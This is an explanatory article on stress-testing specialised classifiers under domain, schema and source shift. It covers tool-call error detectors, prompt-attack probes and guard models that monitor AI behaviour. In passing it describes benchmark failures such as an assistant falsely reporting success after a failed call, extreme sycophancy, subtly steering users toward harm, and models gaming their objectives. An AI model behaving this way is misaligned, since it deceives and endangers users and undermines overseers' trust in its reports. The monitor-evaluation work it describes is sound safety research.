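# Out-of-distribution stress tests for specialised classifiers: domain, schema and source shift

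## What are domain, schema and source shift?

A specialised classifier is a model fine-tuned to make one narrow judgement, such as whether a prompt is an attack or whether a software agent has called the wrong tool. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text and trains it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used open guard models, which screen prompts sent to chatbots, have 2 to 27 billion parameters and learned their task from roughly 10,000 to 87,000 examples. The alternative is to prompt a general model for a verdict without further training. Prompting works where labelled data are scarce, but it misses some of the robustness and performance that fine-tuning can bring, according to *How Useful Is Cross-Domain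 Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026).

A classifier's gains from fine-tuning may not carry over to different data. Alderete and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter classifiers on 29,095 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, and all of them beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on held-out prompts from the same collection. On harmless prompts that look harmful, however, the fine-tuned classifiers raised false alarms 27–66% of the time, compared with 2–3% for the prompted model.

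A distribution shift is a difference between training data and later data. For specialised classifiers, it helps to distinguish three kinds. Domain shift is a change in subject matter, schema shift is a change in the structure of the inputs or in the labels, and source shift is a change in the process that produced and labelled the data.

### What a random split measures

Developers usually test a classifier by shuffling their labelled examples, training on most of them and testing on the rest. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) collected 750 tool calls from each of 18 language models and split them 70/30 for training and testing. Their classifiers are linear probes, which are similar to fine-tuned models but leave the language model unchanged. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input.

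A random split assigns examples to the training and test sets by chance, so both sets share the same topics, formats and labellers. The training distribution is the mix of domains, schemas and sources that the training examples come from. A test on unseen examples from the same mix is an in-distribution test. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) write this condition as P_train(x, y) = P_test(x, y) in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, where x is the input and y is its label. When the two distributions differ, the test is out-of-distribution (OOD).

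Five measures recur in both kinds of test. Take a classifier that flags wrong tool calls, so that "wrong" is the positive class:

- Recall is the share of wrong calls that the classifier flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of correct calls that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged calls that really are wrong.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R).
- AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random wrong call above a random correct one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

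All of these except AUROC depend on the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. *The Formalism Trap* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts when an AI judge will err, on data where about 8.7% of cases are positive. Raising its threshold from 0.50 to 0.98 increased precision from 0.28 to 0.91. AUROC indicates little about performance at any particular threshold. Most of the probes that Yeats and colleagues trained had an AUROC above 0.80, yet for language models of about 8 billion parameters, a threshold that caught 90% of the wrong calls also flagged 50–60% of the correct ones.

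Random splits can overstate how well a classifier handles data from new sources, most clearly in the detection of malicious prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets containing 105,000 attacks and ordinary prompts, and trained probes on the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Under five-fold cross-validation, in which each random fifth of the data serves once as the test set, AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then held out each dataset in turn, training on the other 17 and testing on the one left out. The pooled AUROC fell to 0.912, which means that the chance of a probe ranking an ordinary prompt above an attack rose from 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000.

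The makeup of the collection is part of the explanation. After Fomin merged two near-identical datasets, six of the remaining seventeen held only attacks and five held only ordinary prompts. A classifier can label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset they came from, and a separate classifier that Fomin trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general is called a shortcut. Email formatting would be a shortcut if every email in the training data happened to be harmless. A random split rewards shortcuts because they work equally well on the training and test data. One-sided datasets are not the full explanation, though, because Fomin found a gap of 12.5 percentage points in accuracy on datasets that mix attacks with ordinary prompts.

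Fomin's left-out datasets differ from the others in topic, in format, and in who wrote and labelled them. All these differences together caused the fall in AUROC. Finding out which of them mattered requires a notation that distinguishes them.

### Three indices and a running example

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, attach a third item to every pair of input and label: its domain, d. They treat the data as a mixture of distributions, one per domain, and a shift as a change in the proportions of the mixture. Their d is deliberately broad. It stands for a hospital in one dataset and a camera in another, and elsewhere for a product reviewer or a code repository. Splitting it into three indices gives

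P(x, y | d, s, g)

where d is the domain, s the schema and g the source. The training distribution is then a weighted mix over the combinations that the developers happened to collect:

P_train(x, y) = Σ w(d, s, g) · P(x, y | d, s, g)

A random test set leaves every weight w unchanged. A domain shift replaces the domain d with a new value d′ and keeps the schema s and source g fixed. A schema shift replaces only s, and a source shift replaces only g.

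Work on images offers a precedent for using several indices. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) describe a picture by attributes such as shape and colour. They define a shift as a change in how often the attributes occur, while the process that turns attributes into pictures stays the same. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds on this by altering one attribute and keeping the others uniform. Wiles and colleagues also require that, when the test includes an unseen value of an attribute, the training data contain more than one value of it. This condition matters for text classifiers too, because training on banking, law and recruitment records gives a classifier some evidence that the topic is irrelevant to the judgement, which banking records alone cannot provide.

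Suppose an office assistant, a language model that can act through software tools, serves staff at several firms, including a bank. A bank employee writes "Move Thursday's call with the mortgage client to three o'clock", and the assistant responds with a structured call such as `update_event(event="mortgage call", start="15:00")`. The classifier receives the request, the list of available tools and the call, and returns "wrong" or "correct". For simplicity, the comparison starts from the bank's records, which involve banking tasks, generic office tools, one agent model and one team of annotators.

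In a **domain shift**, the subject matter of the requests changes, as when the classifier is moved to a travel agency. The assistant still has `update_event` and `send_email`, and the agent model and annotators are the same, but the requests now concern itineraries and hotel bookings. The vocabulary is different, and spotting a mistake takes different knowledge, for example that a traveller who lands at midnight can't check in to a hotel an hour earlier.

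**Schema shift** has two forms. The input schema is the structure in which an example arrives: its tools, arguments, fields or tables. In an input-schema shift, the banking tasks stay the same, but `send_email(to, subject, body)` becomes `dispatch_message(recipients, content, channel)`, with subject and body nested inside `content`. A correct call is still correct after translation into the new schema, but the classifier can no longer rely on familiar names. *ToolCritic* (2025) trains a detector of tool-use errors on the tools of a single dialogue dataset and explicitly does not claim that the detector generalises to unseen tool definitions.

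The label schema is the set of classes and the definitions or policy used to decide which class applies. Yeats and colleagues distinguish six kinds of tool-call error, from unparseable syntax to an argument of the right type with the wrong value, whereas *ToolCritic* has eight categories. A label-schema shift can also happen with only two classes. If the bank starts counting unnecessary calls, such as looking up the same file twice, as errors, the records stay the same but some of the correct labels change.

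In **source shift**, the tasks, tools and written rule stay the same, but the records come from a different agent model and different annotators. Agents make different kinds of errors on the same tasks. In the data of Yeats and colleagues, 37% of the calls by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contained an argument of the wrong data type, against 5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1, a model fine-tuned for tool use from the same base. A detector trained on the Llama records could score well by checking little besides types, but this would help much less on the Hermes records. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) nearly isolates the change of agent. It learns sets of small Python checks from GPT-4.1's answers and applies them unchanged to another model's answers to the same benchmark questions, with the same benchmark evaluator supplying the labels. The checks often still helped, though in a few settings they brought no gain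 or a slight loss.

| | Tasks | Tools | Rule for "wrong" | Agent and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banking | Generic office tools | Original | Agent A, team 1 |
| Domain shift | **Travel** | Same | Same | Same |
| Input-schema shift | Same | **Renamed and restructured** | Same | Same |
| Label-schema shift | Same | Same | **Revised** | Same |
| Source shift | Same | Same | Same | **Agent B, team 2** |

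A change to the written labelling rule is a label-schema shift. If new annotators apply the same rule more strictly, that is a source shift, even though the effect on the labels may look identical. Source shift also includes changes to the agent, because a new dataset usually brings both a new agent and new annotators. To find out which of them matters, a tester has to vary them one at a time.

### How these relate to covariate, label and concept shift

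An older vocabulary classifies shifts by which part of the probability distribution changes. The term "dataset shift" goes back to *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, and covers any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in training and testing. The joint distribution can be factored as P(x, y) = P(y | x)P(x) = P(x | y)P(y), and a shift can change any of these factors. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues complained that authors used different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts, and proposed formal definitions.

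In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between input and label, P(y | x), stays the same. In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the class frequencies, P(y), change while the distribution of examples within each class, P(x | y), stays the same. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, so the same input has a different label, or the same label with a different probability. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" mainly for cases where P(x) stays the same, whereas Tamang and colleagues use it whether or not P(x) changes. Moreno-Torres and colleagues put problems in which both P(x) and P(y | x) change in a separate category, and in 2012 they considered such problems impossible to solve.

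These categories can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) distinguishes covariate shifts that change the class proportions from those that don't. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, notes that covariate and label shift can both apply when the input fully determines the label.

Domain, schema and source shift describe what happened to the data in practice, while covariate, label and concept shift describe the statistical result. The University of Pennsylvania lecture notes *distribution shift* treat changes over time, environment or subgroup as mostly "an orthogonal property" to the statistical types. The same applies to domain, schema and source shift, so each can involve any of the statistical types.

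Moving from banking to travel is a covariate shift because the vocabulary changes. If the assistant makes more mistakes with travel dates than with bank appointments, the share of wrong calls also rises. Concept shift can occur too, even if the rule stays the same. "Cancel the transfer" refers to a payment at a bank and to a car from the airport at a travel agency, so the call `delete_event(event="transfer")` is wrong at the bank and right at the travel agency, although the classifier receives the same text both times.

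Source shift often changes prevalence, the share of examples that belong to the positive class. Yeats and colleagues ran some of their agents on a second dataset, Glaive, and the error rate of Hermes-3-Llama-3.1 was 16.4% on the original tasks and 5.1% on Glaive. A classifier that detected these errors with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate on both datasets would have a precision of about 64% on the original tasks and 32% on Glaive, even though it distinguished wrong calls from correct ones equally well on both. New annotators can also add concept shift. Some labels disagree even within a single dataset. Alderete and colleagues found 219 test prompts that also appeared in the training data, and 34 of them had a different label there.

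A pure label-schema shift is the simplest case because it changes P(y | x) but not P(x). It usually also changes prevalence, because a stricter labelling rule makes more calls count as wrong.

Whether input-schema shift is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what the classifier receives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists, among the causes of covariate shift, a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. But if the model receives only the number, this is concept shift, because "30" means frost in Fahrenheit and a warm day in Celsius. Similarly, the tool-call argument `amount=500` is ambiguous unless the input x includes the tool definition that states the currency unit.

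Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when the test inputs lie wholly outside the training inputs. The training distribution fixes P(y | x) only for inputs that it can produce. For other inputs, any value is consistent with the data, so there is no definite answer to whether the relation between input and label has changed. This is true of the raw text of every renamed call, since no training record contains `dispatch_message`. Chen and Xia instead pair test inputs with training inputs, mostly close ones, and compare the labels across each pair. They choose the pairs using optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. The resulting quantity is well defined, but it depends on the chosen measure of closeness, so somebody has to decide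 whether `send_email` and `dispatch_message` count as neighbours.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) makes another distinction that is more directly relevant to shortcuts. In diversity shift, test inputs come from a region absent from training, but the underlying process is unchanged. In correlation shift, a misleading association in the training data weakens or reverses. The travel agency's new vocabulary is diversity shift. If the bank's worst agent happened to write the longest calls, but the new agent's long calls are fine, that is correlation shift. *Change is Hard* (2023) observes that datasets often contain several types of shift at once.

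### The same words in other papers

Much of the literature uses "source" in a different sense. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) calls the training domain the source and the test domain the target. Its "source drop" is a fall from the score on the training domain, whatever the cause. Chen and Xia follow the same convention. *CHORD* (2026), which presents a detector of false statements by language models, uses "source LLMs" to mean the models whose output the detector was trained on, so the two senses coincide there. *CHORD* also tests unseen models and unseen benchmarks separately, and these are different kinds of shift.

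"Domain" is looser still. Calderon and colleagues note that the term lacks a clear and consistent definition and usually refers to a cohesive corpus, which may be distinctive for its topic, style, genre or medium. Tamang and colleagues use the term to include a change in how the features are described, which is a change of input schema in the three-index notation. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) uses the heading "cross-domain" for a test between two datasets, in which one detector's F1 fell from 96.94 to 67.23. Yeats and colleagues also use "cross-domain" for a transfer between datasets in which both the tasks and the tools change. Their probes' AUROC peaked at about 0.70–0.75 in that transfer, compared with 0.92–0.98 within the Glaive dataset.

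The abbreviation LODO is especially easy to misread. Fomin uses it to mean leave-one-dataset-out. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), a paper on how agents choose tools, uses it to mean leave-one-domain-out over 49 tool domains, and treats holding out a whole dataset as a separate test. *The Formalism Trap* also expands it as leave-one-domain-out, but its three "domains" are three datasets. All of these are leave-one-group-out tests, in which each group serves once as the unseen test set, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing what the groups were.

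Even a carefully described test can combine two kinds of shift. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents a model that decides whether an agent should carry out an action, ask a human first or refuse. Its OOD test holds out an entire email service, Mailu, whose tasks and tools never appear in training, so domain and schema both change. The model reached 85% accuracy on this test, compared with 81% for the strongest general model in the comparison. A good score is reassuring about both shifts, but if the score had been bad, readers could not have told whether the new subject or the new tools were to blame.

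## How are test sets built so that each changes only one thing?

Records that differ from the training data in exactly one respect seldom turn up by themselves. A developer who moves the office assistant from a bank to a travel agency usually changes its tools at the same time, and often the agent model and the annotators too. To test one change, the developer has to sort the existing records, set some aside and sometimes make new ones. The work has six steps:

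1. Tag every example with its domain, schema and source.
2. Tabulate which combinations exist.
3. Hold out whole groups.
4. Match the test sets on prevalence, length and difficulty.
5. Remove duplicates that straddle the split.
6. Freeze the model before opening the test sets.

### Tagging and tabulating

Tags are easy to record when data arrive but hard to reconstruct later. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 262,276 records from five public collections, mostly of Reddit posts. The merged file had lost the original identifiers, authors and dates, so they could not check whether the same author or discussion thread appeared in both the training and the test data. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting language models that game their objectives, also merges existing datasets,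 eleven in total, but records the source of each of its 92,761 rows.

The tags also have to come from one vocabulary. If one file uses the tag "finance" and another uses "banking", a domain that looks new may be an old one under a different name. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow fine-tuning, takes the domain labels for its training and test items from a single list, so a tester can hold out every item from a domain used in fine-tuning.

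Suppose the assistant's developer has tagged records from banks and travel agencies. Every bank uses the generic office tools, and every travel agency uses the renamed ones. With two domains, two input schemas and two sources, there are eight possible cells:

| Cell | Domain | Input schema | Source | Records? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Banking | Generic | Agent A, team 1 | Yes | Training and in-distribution test |
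| 2 | **Travel** | Generic | Agent A, team 1 | None | Isolates domain |
| 3 | Banking | **Renamed** | Agent A, team 1 | None | Isolates input schema |
| 4 | Banking | Generic | **Agent B, team 2** | Yes | Isolates source |
| 5 | **Travel** | **Renamed** | Agent A, team 1 | Yes | Mixes domain and schema |
| 6 | **Travel** | Generic | **Agent B, team 2** | None | Mixes domain and source |
| 7 | Banking | **Renamed** | **Agent B, team 2** | None | Mixes schema and source |
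| 8 | **Travel** | **Renamed** | **Agent B, team 2** | Yes | Mixes all three |

A revised labelling rule would add a fourth dimension, which the developer can fill by having annotators relabel records from cell 1.

Cell 4 gives a clean test of source, but nothing in the table separates domain from schema. Take invented figures: the classifier is 92% accurate on unseen records from cell 1 and 74% accurate on cell 5. The drop of 18 points has three possible components,

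18 = D + S + I

where D is the drop from the new domain alone, S is the drop from the new tools alone, and I is whatever extra loss (or saving, if negative) arises when both change together. One equation can't determine three unknowns. A classifier that ignores tool names but knows nothing about travel (D = 18, S = 0) fits the result as well as a classifier that handles travel perfectly but has memorised the tool names (D = 0, S = 18). Ten times as many records from cell 5 would make the 18 more precise without helping to divide it.

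Filling cell 3 would give S, the drop in accuracy from the new tools alone. If accuracy there were 80%, S would be 12 points, and the other 6 points would be D + I, the further drop from changing the domain after the tools have changed. Separating D from I requires cell 2. If accuracy there were 88%, D would be 4 points and I would be 2.

Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, prove a general version of this for models that generate images with requested attributes. When attributes occur only in fixed combinations, the data can't show which attribute accounts for an observed change. Their remedy is a condition called reference coverage. It requires a baseline combination ā such that, for every attribute k and every value v of that attribute,

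P(a_k = v, a_−k = ā_−k) > 0

where a_−k means all the attributes except k. In words, the data must include the baseline and every combination that departs from it in one attribute. In the table these are cells 1 to 4. If attribute k has m_k values, the condition needs 1 + Σ(m_k − 1) cells, so five domains, four schemas and three sources require 10 cells instead of all 60. Demirel and colleagues show that no smaller set isolates every attribute.

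They also show that, without further assumptions, the observed combinations don't determine what happens at a missing one. Good scores in cells 2, 3 and 4 therefore don't guarantee a good score in cell 8. Real deployments often change several things at once, so mixed cells are worth testing directly. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* covers single shifts and combinations of two or three, using 165 pairs of training and test distributions built from five image datasets.

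The choice of cells matters as well as their number. Cells 1, 5, 6 and 7 would include each domain, schema and source twice if all four had records, but the difference between the two banking cells and the two travel cells would combine the effect of domain with the interaction between schema and source. Statisticians call this aliasing. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) addresses this problem in observational data, where some combinations of treatments never occur. It recommends choosing an incomplete design that the records can support and then balancing background characteristics across its cells, although this usually means discarding records from combinations outside the design.

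The developer of an office assistant can produce the missing data more easily than most observational researchers can, because agents are software. Running agent A on travel tasks with the generic tools, and having team 1 label the results, would fill cell 2.

### Holding out groups and matching the test sets

A leave-one-group-out test, such as Fomin's, which held out one dataset at a time, isolates a domain only if the held-out records share their schema and source with records that stay in the training data. If travel is the only domain with renamed tools, holding it out also removes those tools from the training data.

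Groups smaller than a domain or dataset also need to stay on one side of a split. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a widely used time-series archive, points out that a person, device or recording session that supplies data to both sides can also be a shortcut. For the office assistant, all calls that answer the same request should be on the same side. A hash of the prompt, a short code that is identical for identical text, is a convenient group label.

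Each test set should resemble the in-distribution test set in everything except the intended change. Prevalence is the easiest property to match. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of malicious instructions hidden in prompts, uses 250 harmless prompts and 250 attacks in every domain. It also tests changes of domain and structure separately.

When the records already exist, a tester can match them by discarding some. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, compared pneumonia detectors on chest X-rays from two makes of scanner. They sorted the images into strata by pneumonia status and age group, then drew the largest sample from the new scanner that had the same proportions as the original test set. If stratum k should make up a share p_k of the sample and n_k records are available, the largest possible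 sample is

N = min_k (n_k / p_k)

so the scarcest stratum sets the size. Suppose 20% of the bank's calls are wrong, and the travel agency has 400 wrong calls and 3,600 correct ones. The matched travel set has min(400 / 0.2, 3,600 / 0.8) = 2,000 calls, and 2,000 correct calls go unused.

The same method works for length, with bands of token counts as strata, but every additional variable multiplies the number of strata. Two labels, four length bands and three levels of difficulty make 24 strata, and a single sparse one shrinks the whole sample. If travel requests are longer because itineraries have many parts, matching on length also removes part of the domain shift. Testers can report results on both matched and unmatched sets to show how much this matters.

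Difficulty is harder to match because nobody observes it directly. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* reports results for detectors on two datasets of human and machine text, PAN CLEF and COLING. Detectors trained on PAN CLEF scored much lower on COLING, but detectors trained on COLING had F1 scores of 78–83 on PAN CLEF, about the same as on COLING itself. The paper suggests that COLING may be more varied and so provide better training, or that it may be harder. If it is harder, some of the drop from PAN CLEF to COLING is due to difficulty rather than unfamiliar data. For tool calls, the number of dependent steps in the task is a rough but usable proxy for difficulty.

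### Removing duplicates across the split

A copy of a training record in a test set can distort the measured drop in either direction. In the in-distribution test, it raises the starting score and exaggerates the drop, while in the shifted test it hides part of the drop. Both test sets therefore need checking against the training data. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) found that duplicates in tables of numerical and categorical data inflated AUROC by as much as 4.8 percentage points on one dataset. The inflation varied widely, partly because scores already close to 1 had little room to rise.

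*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of data-centre hardware, defines a leakage rate that works for any kind of record. Each record x belongs to a group g(x) of near-duplicates. For a training set T and a test set S,

L(T, S) = |{x ∈ S : g(x) ∈ G_T}| / |S|

where G_T is the set of groups that have a member in T. The rate is the share of test records with a near-duplicate in training. In that benchmark it was 0.75 for a random split, and assigning whole groups to one side or the other brings it to 0 by construction.

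For text, the hard part is deciding what counts as a duplicate. Boulila and colleagues first looked for shared wording by breaking each post into overlapping runs of five words. They flagged a test post if the runs it shared with any training post made up more than about 80% of the distinct runs in the two posts combined. This flagged 29.1% of the test records in a random split.

But 113,081 of the records were automatic rewrites of other posts, made by swapping in synonyms and deleting words, and some differed too much from their originals for the wording check to catch. Boulila and colleagues matched each rewrite to the most similar original post in its class and treated that post as its parent. By this measure, 50.2% of the test records had a relative in the training data. After everything the wording check had flagged was removed, 30% of the remaining records still had one. Every test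 record in the schizophrenia class had one, because the class's 35,000 records came from only 500 original posts.

Filtering could not repair such a split, so they started again. They divided the original posts first, kept each rewrite on the same side as its original, and used only original posts for validation and testing. The wording check then flagged 0.37% of the test set. However, the schizophrenia test class now had 75 posts instead of 3,500, so its results were much more uncertain. They also cite a study of mental-health posts by Hammad and Rababah, who had created extra records before splitting the data. When Hammad and Rababah split by original post instead, macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores across classes, fell from about 0.96 to 0.67. A reader who compared the 0.96 with a score on new data would have blamed a shift for a drop caused by correcting the split.

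A test set that holds out an entire source still needs a check for near-duplicates. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for biomedical data, found thousands of near-duplicate pairs in a test that held out whole studies, and warns that public collections may contain replicated samples across studies. Collections of malicious prompts carry the same risk. Fomin, for example, had to merge two near-identical datasets.

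#### The "unseen" tools in ToolBench

Supposedly new material can reach the training data in ways other than duplication. ToolBench is a collection of machine-written requests, each labelled with the web tools that can serve it. StableToolBench is a test set derived from ToolBench, and some of its test groups are meant to measure performance on unseen tools. In *STUN-Bench*, Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta (2026) compared StableToolBench with ToolBench's pool of 196,023 requests, which other researchers use to train models that retrieve suitable tools. All 729 test requests were in the pool, identical except for capitals and spacing.

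Deleting those requests did not make the tools new, because the pool had other labelled requests for all 172 tools in the two single-tool "unseen" groups. Chakraborty and colleagues removed exact and near-exact copies of the test requests, then trained a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies. It chose the right tool 81.7% of the time, 23 percentage points higher than their best system built on a language model. The remaining requests had been written from the same tool descriptions as the test requests and shared their vocabulary.

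Their new split also removes any request labelled with one of the 172 tools (the label rule, 20,289 items) and any request that names one of them in its text or attached information (the mention rule, 83,114 items). The mention rule affects results far less, even though it removes more items. In their main retrieval test, adding it to the label rule changed the share of requests with a correct tool among the top five candidates by only about one point.

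Comparing two retrievers trained on pools of equal size, one without the 172 held-out tools and one with them, shows the effect of seeing those tools in training. Equal size matters because holding out a group also shrinks the training set, which can lower scores by itself. On requests for the held-out tools, the retriever trained without them had a correct tool among its top five candidates 87.3% of the time, and the one trained with them 92.9%, a gap of 5.6 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.2). On an unrelated collection of tools, the two scored within half a point of each other, which suggests that the gap comes from training on the held-out tools rather than from a general difference in quality.

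The leak could reverse a conclusion. Chakraborty and colleagues compared a system that searches tool descriptions with one that also searches past requests shared between organisations. With every test tool in the pool, shared requests raised accuracy from 52.8% to 58.7%, but on the clean split they lowered it to 42.2%. The reversal does not depend entirely on holding out tools, since in a single run with a stricter duplicate filter, shared requests already did worse than descriptions alone (48.0%).

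These results concern tool selection, and a detector of wrong calls may gain more or less from the same exposure. The split also changes tool names and subjects together, since a new air-quality service, for example, brings both. To separate the two, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) masks the names of known tools while keeping the domain fixed.

### Checking that the right thing is new

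A test set may contain no duplicates and still fail to differ from the training data in the intended way. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) checked for this directly in MOOD, a benchmark that tests whether guard models can recognise kinds of bad behaviour that were missing from their training. Existing guard models were trained on vast safety datasets, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. They built seven test sets, each with a failure that the restricted set was supposed to lack, such as an assistant that reports success after a function call has failed.

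For each test set, the researchers wrote down the property that should make it new to the guard models. For extreme sycophancy, it was flattery that goes well beyond encouragement. A language model judged whether sampled conversations from the test sets and from the guard models' training data had the property. Depending on the set, between 92.8% and 100% of the test conversations had it. In the training data, the figure was below 3% for six of the seven properties and 7.8% for the seventh, "controlling" behaviour, in which the assistant subtly steers the user towards harm.

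Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judge. But the mistakes they print are all test conversations in which the judge missed the property, so they don't show that the training matches were false. If even a tenth of the 7.8% were real, the training set would contain roughly 660 examples of controlling behaviour. The guard model also recognised this failure best. A version built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 caught 82.7% of the controlling conversations and at most half of those in any other set. Prior exposure may have helped, or controlling behaviour may simply resemble the ordinary harmful conversations in the training data. The audit can't distinguish these explanations, but it does show that the result for controlling behaviour needs more caution than the others.

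Feng and colleagues also checked whether surface features distinguished the test conversations from the training data. They plotted token count and Flesch–Kincaid grade, a reading level based on word and sentence length, for each test set and for the training data. The distributions overlapped heavily, so neither measure alone would identify the test conversations. Other surface features might, such as the opening message that lists the available tools in the function-calling conversations. A more demanding check would train a small classifier on such features to tell test records from training records. An AUROC close to 0.5 would mean that the classifier did little better than chance.

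MOOD also comes close to a single-change design in one respect. Three of its test sets take their prompts from the same distribution as the training data and change only the assistant's response, while the other four also use unusual prompts. The Gemma-based guard model caught 37–83% of the failures in the first three sets. In the other four, it caught 46% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and less than 3% of the failures in each of the other three sets. The unusual prompts may have made the failures harder to recognise, but the failures themselves also differ between the sets.

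Another set contains safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili, to catch monitors that flag anything unfamiliar. The guard model alone flagged none of them. When Feng and colleagues combined the guard model with a detector that measures how far a conversation's internal representation lies from those of the training data, the combination flagged 98.4%. Without this set, the combination's better recall on the seven failures would have seemed to have no drawback.

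### Freezing the model

All these precautions fail if developers adjust the classifier after seeing its results on the shifted tests. They need to fix the weights, the decision threshold, the choice among trained versions and any rule for combining models in advance, because each of these can be tuned to the test set.

Feng and colleagues set their threshold so that 1% of safe in-distribution conversations would raise an alarm. To combine a guard model with a novelty detector, they gave the detector the largest weight that did not reduce recall on in-distribution failures. They made both choices using the in-distribution test sets, so scores on those sets may be slightly inflated, but they used no shifted data. Boulila and colleagues used even the in-distribution test set only to report results. They divided their validation data into five parts and used different parts to select models and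 to adjust confidence scores.

Developers can also create the test set after training ends. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) generated its main benchmark this way, removed exact copies of training documents, and assembled a second test set from sources held out of training. According to the paper, synthetic documents may still resemble the training data in distribution. Sealed, pre-registered test sets offer stronger protection because they also prevent a developer from choosing which results to report.

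### Constructing a shift instead of collecting it

Some cells stay empty however long a developer waits; for example, no bank may ever adopt the travel agencies' tools. Developers can instead construct the missing records by altering existing ones. Each altered record can be compared with its original, so topic, prevalence and much of the difficulty match automatically. Collected records, unlike altered ones, are realistic by definition, but they usually differ in several ways at once.

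A test built by altering existing examples is valid only if their original labels remain correct. *PIDS-Bench* wraps prompts in structured data, pads them with surrounding text or adds a prefix that looks like an official instruction. Its developers designed these changes to preserve the prompts' meaning and checked them during construction, but no independent annotators labelled the altered prompts. The paper advises the most caution with the instruction-like prefix, because it is the change most likely to turn a borderline prompt into an attack.

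Tool calls permit a stricter check, since a computer can execute them. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, began with 168 operations in 12 domains and 2,748 requests, each with a known correct sequence of actions. They then rewrote the tool definitions with nine operators. A tool for setting a thermostat, originally `set_thermostat(zone, mode, temperature)`, shows what each operator does:

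| Operator | Result |
|---|---|
| Merge | One tool covers many functions: `execute(operation="set_thermostat", ...)` |
| Split | An argument moves into the name: `set_thermostat_mode_heat(zone, temperature)` |
| Nest arguments | The arguments move inside a single object, `options` |
| Rename | The name changes, for example to `fn_1748c5` |
| Strip descriptions | The explanatory text disappears |
| Reorder arguments | The temperature comes first and the zone last |
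| Transaction | Separate calls open a transaction, write each argument and commit |
| Reference resolution | One call converts "upstairs" into a code, and a second call uses the code |
| Schema discovery | The agent must request the list of functions before it can call one |

Different settings of these operators gave 32 schemas, including the original. To validate a schema, Liu and colleagues translated the correct actions for a task into the new format and replayed them. An adapter converted each call back into the original operations, and the schema passed only if the recovered actions matched the correct ones and left the environment in the same state. About 50,000 such checks found three programming errors before the experiments began and none afterwards. Every schema applies to the same tasks in all 12 domains, so the test sets cover every combination of domain and schema.

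The experiments tested agents that make tool calls, not classifiers that judge them. The agents' success rate ranged from 0% to 97% depending only on the schema. Part of that range reflects extra work, because schemas that permit the same actions can require different numbers of calls. Under the transaction operator, for example, setting the thermostat takes five calls instead of one. The definition of a fully merged tool also varied in length, averaging about 830, 1,300 or 1,815 tokens depending on how it arranged its arguments. Renaming, reordering and nesting are therefore better suited to a tester who wants to change the schema but not the length or number of calls.

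Adapting the method to the office assistant's classifier would fill cell 3, with two extra precautions. First, wrong calls need a separate check, because replaying correct actions does not validate them. For example, if an agent passes the invalid mode "warm", the translated call after a split refers to a tool, `set_thermostat_mode_warm`, that does not exist. The call is still wrong, but an argument error has become a tool-name error, which matters if the label schema distinguishes the two. Second, the test set should include only translations of records that the classifier did not train on, because a translated training record is closely related to the original, like the rewritten posts in the mental-health data.

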